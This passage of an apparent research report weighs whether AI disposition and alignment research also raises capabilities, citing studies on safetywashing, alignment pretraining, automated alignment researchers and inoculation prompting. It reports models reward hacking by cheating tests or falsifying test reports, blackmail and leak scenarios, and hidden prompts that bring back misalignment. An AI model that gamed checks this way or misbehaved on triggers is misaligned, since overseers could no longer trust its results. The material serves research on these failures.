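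However, these results come from making models worse, and the effects of good training may not simply be the opposite of those of bad training. A doctor who starts lying to patients still knows as much medicine as before, but one who becomes more careful may make fewer mistakes. The gains on SWE-Bench Pro could likewise come from greater care. If so, such training would help models that often fail through carelessness, but would help less as they approached the limit of their ability.

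### How to test for transfer

Researchers could settle this by using a finding from research on dispositions to change how they train a skill, then checking whether the new training works better. They could start with out-of-context reasoning, since it seems the most likely to transfer. They would first find out which ways of presenting biographical facts make a model most likely to connect them. They would then present facts about an unfamiliar programming library to another model in the same way, scattered across many documents, and test it on programs that require several of those facts.

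The researchers would have to compare against the best recipe that a capability team already uses, giving it the same computing power and tuning effort. Otherwise a weak baseline could make an old idea look like a discovery. They would also need to repeat each training run several times.

They should also check whether the model has gained ability or only become more reliable. Suppose a model trained with the standard recipe solves 40 of 100 problems on its first attempt, and 60 at least once in 50 attempts. If the new recipe raises the first figure to 50 and leaves the second at 60, it has probably made existing ability easier to use. If the second figure rises to 75, the model can solve problems within 50 attempts that it couldn't before. A company might pay for either improvement, but only the second would clearly contradict the argument from selection.

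The beneficial-trait experiment comes closest to this test, because it compared two recipes with equal computation and found higher scores on capability tests. It wasn't designed to find the best recipe for programming, so it can't show that a capability team would have gained anything. A clear success with the programming library would be strong evidence that disposition research can produce capability uplift. A failure would be weaker evidence against this, because a different lesson, or a better way of applying the same one, might still work.

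## Whether dispositions can be changed without changing capability

In OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits, the same training improved a model's behaviour and raised its scores in programming and science. If behaviour and capability always improved together, nobody could make a model safer without also making it more capable. To test for this link, some researchers compare many finished models to see whether the more capable ones also behave better. Others retrain a single model to behave better, then check whether its abilities have changed.

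### A single score for capability

To compare models, researchers first need a measure of general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, built one from 12 benchmarks, or standard tests, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense:

1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have the same mean and spread.
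2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most.
3. They used this weighted sum as each model's capability score: score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where each z is a rescaled benchmark result and each w is its weight.
4. They ranked the models by this score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

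A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Higher safety results always meant safer behaviour.

Models that do well on one capability test usually do well on others. A single score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models in the study, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks.

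The safety benchmarks gave very different results:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safety training | −31% |
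| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher score on the ETHICS benchmark as an advance in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

ETHICS tests a model's knowledge of what is right, which is a capability. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model behaves, and scores on neither improved with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference between knowledge and propensity may explain the pattern, but they warn against relying on it without measuring each benchmark.

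The correlation of −67% for sycophancy is strong, though the result is sometimes taken to mean that sycophancy and capability are independent. The more capable chat models were generally more sycophantic, so greater capability didn't reduce sycophancy by itself. The result leaves open whether a developer could reduce sycophancy without affecting capability.

### Newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and newer ones don't show the same pattern. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without an opinion from the user. For the questions a model answered correctly without an opinion, they measured how often it switched to a wrong answer when the user suggested one. Larger models switched less often, but they were no better at recovering from their own mistakes.

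The type of question may explain the difference from 2024. Much of the earlier research on sycophancy used questions with disputed answers, where knowledge gives a model little reason to disagree with the user. Seo and colleagues used only questions with one verifiable answer. A small model may answer such a question correctly but with little confidence, then defer to a user who seems sure. Some of the improvement in larger models could therefore come from firmer knowledge, even if they are as inclined to please as smaller ones.

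Two other comparisons found little change in sycophancy. According to *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 91.9% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, up from 62.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash eleven months earlier, but it was no better at resisting sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. Sycophancy has increased, decreased or stayed level as capability has grown, depending on the test and the models, which would be surprising if capability determined how sycophantic a model is.

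Results for AI agents are similarly mixed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones completed more retail tasks (correlation 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the researchers enlarged the group to 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, though the data were too uncertain to rule out −0.44. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks was 0.08 in the original group and 0.34 in the larger one.

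A pattern found in a small group of models can also be due to chance. Wang and colleagues at first found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

A model can score well on some safety tests because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) designed *PropensityBench* to avoid this problem. They gave each agent a task and two simulated tools that could both complete it, one safe and one harmful. They explicitly warned the agent about the harmful tool, but the safe one kept returning errors. They then added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Since both tools were equally easy to use, the agent's choice depended much less on skill.

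With this design, Sehwag and colleagues found that models' general capability was largely unrelated to how often they chose the harmful tool. But understanding still had some effect. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool 15.8% of the time when the tool's name suggested harm and 59.3% of the time when the name sounded harmless, despite identical warnings. A model that reasoned more carefully about consequences might have behaved better with the same aims.

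Safety may also not be a single quantity that can be compared with capability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. They needed three factors to explain most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A developer could improve one of these without changing the others.

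### Why comparing models is not enough

Newer AI models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safe behavior can rise together even if neither affects the other. A correlation near zero can also mislead. If greater capability makes models more willing to deceive people, but developers spend more on safety training for their most capable models, the two effects could cancel out. Comparing models from the same developer removes some of this problem. When Wang and colleagues did so, the correlations with capability differed in sign between developers, averaging −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Models with similar capability scores also behaved differently depending on who had made them. This suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal, but to learn whether one property can change without the other, researchers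 have to try changing it.

### Alignment pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* by changing how the training data portrayed AI. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, including one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text plus invented documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the total and included news articles, research papers and film plots.

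The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. On scenarios similar to those in the documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents did so 9% of the time. On scenarios for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI from the training data helped less, reducing the rate on the first set of scenarios from 45% to 31%.

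Much of the difference remained after both models went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

Tice and colleagues also compared the post-trained models on seven capability benchmarks. The ordinary model averaged 49%, the model that had seen the extra documents throughout training averaged 45%, and versions that had seen them only near the end averaged 47%. The model that had seen them throughout had larger losses on some benchmarks. Its score was 74% rather than 85% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and 55% rather than 66% on PIQA, a test of practical common sense. Instruction following was unaffected.

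Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to measure how much the scores vary by chance. They suggest that the ordinary data may have had an advantage, because its creators had tuned it on several of the same benchmarks. The experiment is good evidence that a large change in one measure of disposition needn't bring a similarly large change in capability, but it doesn't show that capability stayed the same.

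### Attempts to scale the idea

Choosing between two written options is very different from working as an agent, and a model with 6.9 billion weights is small by current standards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes adding the same documents to the mid-training of a model similar to o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

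The three versions did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond or on competitive programming problems. On Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the versions behaved as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the differences mostly disappeared. On some tests, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI behaved better than the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. OpenAI's researchers have no good explanation, but suggest that either kind of text might make misconduct more salient to the model and help it learn good behaviour later.

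The equal capability scores are therefore weak evidence that dispositions can be separated from capability, because we would expect a treatment that barely changes a model's dispositions in realistic settings to leave its capability unchanged too.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that later training can easily override the effect. The researchers invented a shipping business in which a model chooses crews, either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. They trained one model on a large collection of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model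 still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Other teams have had better results with different documents and training:

- In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, documents about the principles Claude should follow, along with stories about admirable AIs, improved its behaviour on tests that didn't resemble them.
- Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical fine-tuning and found that they could adopt different values depending on what they had read beforehand.
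- *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes similar training for Gemini 3 Flash, in which later fine-tuning on example conversations instilled the traits robustly.

The effect that the text a model is trained on has on its dispositions therefore depends heavily on later training. A developer using this method would have to check both behaviour and capability again at the end of training.

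### Ten alignment failures

A larger body of evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and power-seeking. The other models were open and had between 2 and 7 billion parameters.

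For each failure, the work went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research and wrote a shared guide to promising methods.
2. Five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it.
3. A monitor read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip.
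5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where the other agents could see it.
6. The agents revised their ideas and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

For example, a method that raised an honesty score from 40% to 70% would have closed half of the gap. The researchers measured each failure on three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of the gap on one and 40% on the other would give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%. Closing none of the gap on one benchmark would give zero regardless of the other result, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving a single test.

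Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

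Twenty-eight experienced human researchers also had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures. But the comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from roughly 150 attempts at each failure, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

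### What the capability check could detect

A method can stop a model from lying by damaging it until it can't say anything coherent. To exclude such methods, Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on three capability benchmarks: 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of the three scores fell entirely below the original model's interval.

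A confidence interval shows the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of questions. For a score p on n questions, it extends in each direction by roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the original model scores 75% on 200 prompts, its interval runs from 69% to 81%. A trained model that scores 63% still passes, because its interval reaches almost 70% and so overlaps the original's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 points, and that it "rules out a collapse" without showing that capability is unchanged.

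The detailed results suggest some real losses. IFEval scores fell for all ten of the methods that the researchers reported, and for five of them the fall was between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these falls could be chance. But if the methods had no effect and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, ten falls out of ten would happen only about once in a thousand times:

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

The true probability is somewhat higher, because the ten cases share test questions and some of the original models. The method for reducing reward hacking also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. Anthropic's statement that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong, although the company also says the fixes may have harmed abilities it didn't measure.

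It's also unclear whether the drops in IFEval scores reflect a loss of capability. A model that has learned to be more careful may exceed a word limit to add a warning, even though it could still count the words. To find out, the researchers would have to elicit the model's best performance.

For anyone worried about speeding up AI, the main problem is that the check detects only losses. A method that made a model 15 points better at mathematics would pass. MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten methods, but the samples were too small to show whether any of the rises were real. The check also left out programming, research and long tasks, which matter most for further AI progress. It's a reasonable way to stop agents from making a model safe by making it useless, but it can't rule out that a method increases capability.

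### A fix and the knowledge behind it

Even if better tests showed that a fix to a model's disposition had left its capability unchanged, capability researchers might still learn something valuable from the fix, because they could apply the same knowledge to a different problem. Similarly, a surgeon might discover a better stitch while removing a harmless mole. The stitch wouldn't make that patient any stronger, but other surgeons could use it in heart operations.

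The Anthropic study contains a good example of how this could happen. Fine-tuning a model on one thing often makes it forget others. An agent working on sycophancy found a technique in research on continual learning, which tries to teach models new things without erasing what they already know. In this technique, the model being trained writes its own answers and a frozen copy of the original model scores each word, which keeps the new model close to the old one. The agent added the technique to the shared guide and recommended it as a way to protect capability scores that takes few resources.

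In this case, safety researchers borrowed from more general research. But suppose the agent had invented a better technique while trying to make a model less flattering. The resulting model would be franker but no more capable, so comparing its scores before and after would show no capability uplift. Yet a company that wanted to teach a model chemistry without making it worse at French could use the technique immediately, because it leaves the model's other abilities alone.

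Alignment pretraining raises the same issue. Tice and colleagues found that they could add their stories about good AI in the last 1% of training and keep most of the benefit. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they used about ten times as much material throughout training. A developer might do the same with textbooks. Baines and colleagues used the same training procedure for their shipping charter and for the rules of a fictional programming language, so the procedure isn't specific to dispositions. However, developers already use mid-training to teach skills, so they would probably gain little from learning that it also works for behaviour.

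The system that ran the Anthropic agents may be more useful than any of the fixes they found. Anthropic has released it publicly, and someone could replace the safety benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks and set the agents to work on capability. The study also includes some advice on organizing such agents. On sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap with a forum for sharing results and 17.1% without it. They closed 29.4% with a survey of earlier research and 20.7% without it. Each comparison used only one run per condition, so the differences might not be reliable. AI companies have probably built similar systems, but smaller groups may not have.

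A fix can raise a model's capability without teaching capability researchers anything new. If safety researchers find that a model was trained on thousands of wrong arithmetic answers, removing those answers will probably improve its arithmetic, but every developer already knows that wrong answers make bad training data.

The novelty of a finding is a better guide to whether it would help capability researchers than the scores of the model it fixed. The methods in the Anthropic study passed the capability check, but stronger evidence of low capability uplift is that most of the agents' work refined known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is a published technique. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization, a common way of training a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Capability researchers would probably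 find little in this work that they couldn't already read elsewhere.

### A two-sided test

A better test would measure the effect of a fix on the model and, separately, the usefulness of the knowledge behind it.

For the model, researchers could decide in advance how large a change in capability they would accept, such as 3 percentage points in either direction. They would call capability unchanged only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lay between −3 and +3. With a method like this, an imprecise experiment can't pass just because it failed to detect anything. It would take many more questions. For two models that each score about 75%, an interval of ±2 points requires roughly 3,600 questions per benchmark:

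1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 3,600) ≈ 0.02.

Researchers could use fewer questions if they compared the two models' answers to each one. They should also repeat the training, include programming and long tasks in the tests, and elicit the best performance from both models.

Researchers could measure how useful a new finding about dispositions is for improving capabilities by running a larger version of the transfer test proposed for out-of-context reasoning, using a system like the one Chen and colleagues built. They would ask many groups of agents to improve a small model's programming, with equal time and computing power. A randomly chosen half would have the new finding in their shared guide to earlier research, while the others would have an equally long description of something already well known. If the groups with the finding consistently produced models that programmed better, the finding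 would provide capability uplift, regardless of its effect on the model in the original study.

The cost would be modest by the standards of AI research. Chen and colleagues estimate that each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, and 60 such groups about $58,000, plus the chips for training. A small benefit might still be hard to detect, because some groups will do much better than others by luck.

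The two measurements could easily give different results. The improved technique against forgetting would leave the corrected model's capability unchanged but help the agents train better programmers. Removing wrong arithmetic answers would improve the corrected model, but the agents would gain nothing from being told about it. A finding that had no effect on either measurement would be a much better candidate for safe publication than one that had only been shown not to reduce capability.

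Even then, some doubt would remain. Half an hour of training on a small model may be too little to show the effect of an idea that matters only at a much larger scale, and today's agents may miss a use that a person would notice years later. If the agents succeed, they will also have found a better way to train a skill, which is what the test's designers want to avoid. The researchers would need to keep the agents' methods private, at least until they knew the result.

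## Inoculation prompting and training on flawed data

Training data often teaches a useful skill and a bad habit at the same time. A developer can throw away the flawed examples, pay people to correct them, or train on them anyway and accept some of the habit. With inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the flawed answers but adds an instruction to produce the flaw, then drops the instruction after training. In normal use, the model shows less of the habit than if it had trained on the same answers without the instruction.

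Two groups developed inoculation prompting separately and published it in October 2025. Both wanted to make models better behaved, but a company could also use the method to train more skilled models on flawed data. It is therefore one of the clearest cases in which a finding about dispositions might help capability research.

### Learning from solutions that cheat

Suppose a coding problem asks for a function that adds up a list of prices, and comes with one test, in which the prices are 2, 3 and 5. A proper solution adds up the prices. A cheating solution returns 10 whatever the prices are, which passes the test but is useless for anything else. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small open model, Qwen 2 7B, on solutions of the second kind:

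1. They collected Python problems and paired each one with a solution that cheats its test.
2. They added an instruction to each problem. One version told the model that its code "should only work on the provided test case" and fail on other inputs.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the problems, with the instruction included and the cheating solutions unchanged.
4. They gave the model new problems without the instruction.
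5. They ran its answers on the visible test and two hidden ones. An answer that passed only the visible test counted as cheating.

The models trained with an instruction cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained without one. Two of the four instructions produced models that solved more problems than the original model, although every solution in the training data was a cheat. All four also worked better than training on the data as it was and asking for honest solutions afterwards.

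A model can't learn to add from a function that always returns 10. Wichers and colleagues think the models learned from these examples to follow instructions and write valid Python, without picking up the habit of cheating. This report would class that as mostly elicitation, because Qwen 2 7B was a base model that had probably seen plenty of correct code but had not been trained as an assistant. Mixtral, which already followed instructions, improved only slightly over the original model.

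Other data contained more of the skill that the researchers wanted. In one experiment, a model learned to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and all the others were neutral or negative, so it could take the shortcut of checking whether a review mentioned ambiance. When the researchers tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. In another experiment, a model learned from Reddit replies that were both persuasive and abusive. Four of five instructions made its replies less abusive, and the replies also became slightly more persuasive. In experiments on sycophancy, success depended heavily on the exact wording of the instruction.

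### Keeping one trait and dropping another

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, separated the traits more cleanly with an artificial example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems with correct answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The model then answered ordinary requests in capitalized Spanish. When they included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

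They repeated this with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B. After training with the Spanish instruction, it gave capitalized English answers 75% of the time, and after training with the capitals instruction, it gave uncapitalized Spanish answers 96% of the time. No answer in the training data had either combination. But the 75% figure fell to 35% when the researchers left "Be concise" out of the test prompt, so small details of the set-up matter a lot.

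Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment, using three sets of training data: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The same instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the broad misalignment with all three.

The models still learned the narrow habit, however. Those trained on insecure code kept writing it when the instruction was removed. They scored about as well on MMLU and GPQA as models trained on the same code without the instruction, though fine-tuning had lowered both groups' accuracy somewhat. The instruction therefore blocked the side effect but not the main lesson, and a capability team would want the same result whenever the main lesson is a skill.

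### Why the instruction might work

During fine-tuning, the algorithm generally changes a model more when the model gave the training answer a low probability. A standard measure of how far the model was from expecting an answer is

surprise = −ln P(answer | prompt),

where P is the probability that the model gives the answer after reading the prompt, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a model would cheat on a plain coding problem 2% of the time, a cheating solution has a surprise of 3.9. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 60%, the surprise drops to 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) The algorithm then has much less to correct, and so less reason to make cheating the model's default. Tan and colleagues propose this explanation, and suggest that the model may learn to show the trait only when something in the prompt calls for it.

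Researchers tested inoculation prompting with a made-up association. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob and in capitals when the prompt called it Alice. Then they fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish. Including "You are Bob" in the fine-tuning prompts reduced how much the model learned to answer in Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals. In a similar experiment with German, using the name Alice had no such effect on a model that hadn't first learned the association. The instruction's effect seems to depend on what the model already expects.

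Wichers and colleagues found results that mostly fit the lower-surprise explanation. They measured how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training and how well it prevented the behaviour afterwards. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies and 0.57 for cheating by Mixtral. But the instructions also reduced cheating by Qwen 2 7B, which lower surprise can't explain, because none of them had made that model cheat before training.

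Another result is hard to explain. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on honest solutions, it performed about as well whether or not the training prompts included the instruction to cheat. In a forum post that introduced both papers, also called *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the team suggested that the instruction may lead the model to predict worse behaviour than the data contains, so training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona. This explanation is close to the persona selection model.

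Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, offer a less favorable explanation for part of the effect. If a fixed sentence appears throughout training but not in the test, a model may learn to show its new traits only when the sentence is present. They call this conditionalization, and it can happen even when the sentence is irrelevant. In several of their experiments, starting every prompt with a random fact, such as one about the rotation of Venus, weakened some of the traits that the model would otherwise have shown.

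Conditionalization can't explain the whole effect. Tan and colleagues tried a sentence that closely resembled one of their successful instructions but didn't mention a fault in the code, and it did nothing to prevent emergent misalignment. Riché and Warncke themselves think genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds.

To the extent that conditionalization explains the results, it makes the method less useful for both safety and capabilities. The model still has the unwanted trait and can show it when given the right instruction, and it may need the same instruction to show the wanted trait. Riché and Warncke tried to fix this by wording the instruction in thousands of different ways. The wanted trait usually recovered, at least partly, but in most of the experiments some of the unwanted trait also returned.

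They also warn that these experiments can be misread. If an instruction asks for exactly what the training answers contain, the model may have almost nothing left to learn. It will then cheat less in the test simply because it has barely changed. The model is no less safe than before, but a developer who wanted it to learn something has wasted the training run.

### Steering during training

A developer who can change a model's internal activity doesn't need a written instruction. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in a model's internal state. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers can find such a direction automatically from a short description of the trait. They collect the model's internal states in two groups, one in which it shows the trait and one in which it doesn't, and take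 the difference between the averages:

v = average state with the trait − average state without it.

Developers can then suppress the trait in a finished model by steering it away from the trait's vector, v. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning. If the training answers are full of flattery, the algorithm would normally push the model towards flattery to reproduce them. With the flattery vector added, the model already leans that way, so its weights don't have to change as much. When the developer stops adding the vector, the model should flatter people less than if it had trained on the same answers without it. Anthropic describes the technique as a variant of inoculation prompting.

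The two methods suit different developers. Anyone who can edit training prompts can try inoculation, and Tan and colleagues did so through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, without access to the model's weights. Preventative steering requires access to the weights, but it lets the developer adjust how strongly to add the trait, and it might work on base models that don't follow instructions well. With both methods, someone must first identify the unwanted trait. Both could also help a company train a model in a skill using flawed examples, because a vector for flattery works the same way whatever else the model learns from the data.

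### Reward hacking in realistic training

In both October 2025 papers, the models copied answers someone else had written. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model finds its own ways to get a high score, some of which may be cheats that nobody anticipated. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in late 2025, using coding tasks from the company's real training process. They told the models about possible cheats, either in a prompt or through invented documents, and then trained them on tasks where the cheats would work. One cheat ends the program before the tests can fail, and another changes the test report to show that every test passed.

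According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways. Later safety training stopped this misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. Inoculation prompting, which gives models permission to cheat, reduced the misalignment by 75–90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn in pre-training to associate cheating with bad characters, and that the permission breaks this association.

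The method may work better here than in ordinary fine-tuning because the model writes its own answers with the instruction in its prompt, and usually reasons before it answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested both factors by training models to give wrong answers to trivia questions. They then put the training instruction back into the prompt and asked unrelated questions. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% after training on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers without reasoning and 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning.

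The result has been hard to reproduce with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes an attempt at the UK's AI Security Institute. The models usually learned to cheat, but became misaligned on only some tests. The researchers also trained a model with 7 billion weights under six different instructions, including one that asked it to cheat and one that told it not to. It learned to cheat under all six, and soonest when asked to. Inoculation had no clear benefit, and on two of the tests the highest rates of misalignment came with inoculation prompts. The experiment used one small model that wasn't very misaligned to begin with, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

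A model with permission to cheat can get a high score without solving the problem, so it practises cheating instead of programming. Inoculation may stop the cheating from damaging the rest of the model's character, but a badly designed task still teaches programming poorly, so a developer who wants the model to program better has to repair the tests.

The benefit is larger when only some of the tasks are faulty. If 95% of the tasks in a long training run are sound and the model learns to cheat on the other 5%, a developer who didn't use inoculation might have to discard the model or spend months repairing its behaviour. With inoculation, the developer may be able to keep what the model learned from the sound tasks. This is deployability uplift, because inoculation doesn't make the model more skilled, although avoiding a repeat of an expensive run also frees computing power for the next one.

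### When the bad behaviour comes back

The hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found in other fine-tuned models can also remain after inoculation prompting. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without the instruction, the model usually behaved well, but it became misaligned again when the prompt called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

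In another experiment, the researchers again trained models on the 90 harmless facts that had led a model to take on the identity of Adolf Hitler, but added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In nine of ten training runs, the model almost never gave its name as Hitler when tested without the instruction, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without it. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some of the models also claimed to be Hitler after the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could have this effect.

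Wichers and colleagues found a related problem in two of the six models they tested, which became more likely to misbehave when a prompt explicitly asked them to. The researchers suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses harmful requests.

Hidden triggers reduce the safety value of inoculation much more than its capability value. Safety researchers worry about rare situations that nobody has thought to test, and even a harmless sentence that shares only a few words with the training prompt can be a trigger. A company selling a coding assistant may be satisfied if the product works for nearly all of its customers, and it can avoid known triggers because it writes the assistant's system prompt. The company could therefore keep most of the commercial benefit of inoculation even if the method turned out to be a poor defence against serious misalignment.

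Developers can at least combine inoculation prompting with alignment pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that the effect of inoculation differs by less than 3 percentage points between models with that pretraining and an ordinary model of the same size. This matters because one safety method can easily undo another. The result doesn't show whether the combination removes the triggers.

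### What a developer gains over filtering

Many developers already have a way to deal with flawed data, which is to find the bad examples and delete them. Inoculation is worth using for capabilities only if it does better than this. Roughly,

gain over filtering = cost of finding the bad examples + value of the skill in them − damage from the habit that remains − loss of wanted traits.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has 100,000 worked solutions, that 30,000 of them contain a bad habit, and that checking each solution costs $1. Filtering would cost $100,000 and leave 70,000 examples, while inoculation would cost almost nothing and keep all 100,000. If the 30,000 are good proofs that begin with a line of flattery, they might be as valuable as the rest. But if they are functions that always return 10, they teach little more than how to format Python, which the 70,000 good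 solutions already teach.

So inoculation is most useful when the skill and the fault are separate parts of the same answer and nearly every example has the fault. For example, Wichers and colleagues selected Reddit replies that were both persuasive and abusive, so deleting the abusive ones would have left very little to train on.

Even then, the company could have a language model rewrite the flawed answers, as in earlier work that Tan and colleagues mention. This would keep the proof and remove the flattery. Rewriting takes some computing power, but it leaves no hidden trigger. As AI gets cheaper and better at editing, inoculation saves less. Rewriting is harder when the answers are at the limit of what current models can do, because the model may miss the fault or damage the solution. Inoculation could improve capabilities in such cases, provided that someone understands the fault well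 enough to describe it.

Clean data also seems to give better results. In the experiment with restaurant reviews, even the best instruction didn't recover all of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. A fair comparison would give filtering, rewriting and inoculation the same total budget, including the cost of checking examples, and see which produces the most skilled model.

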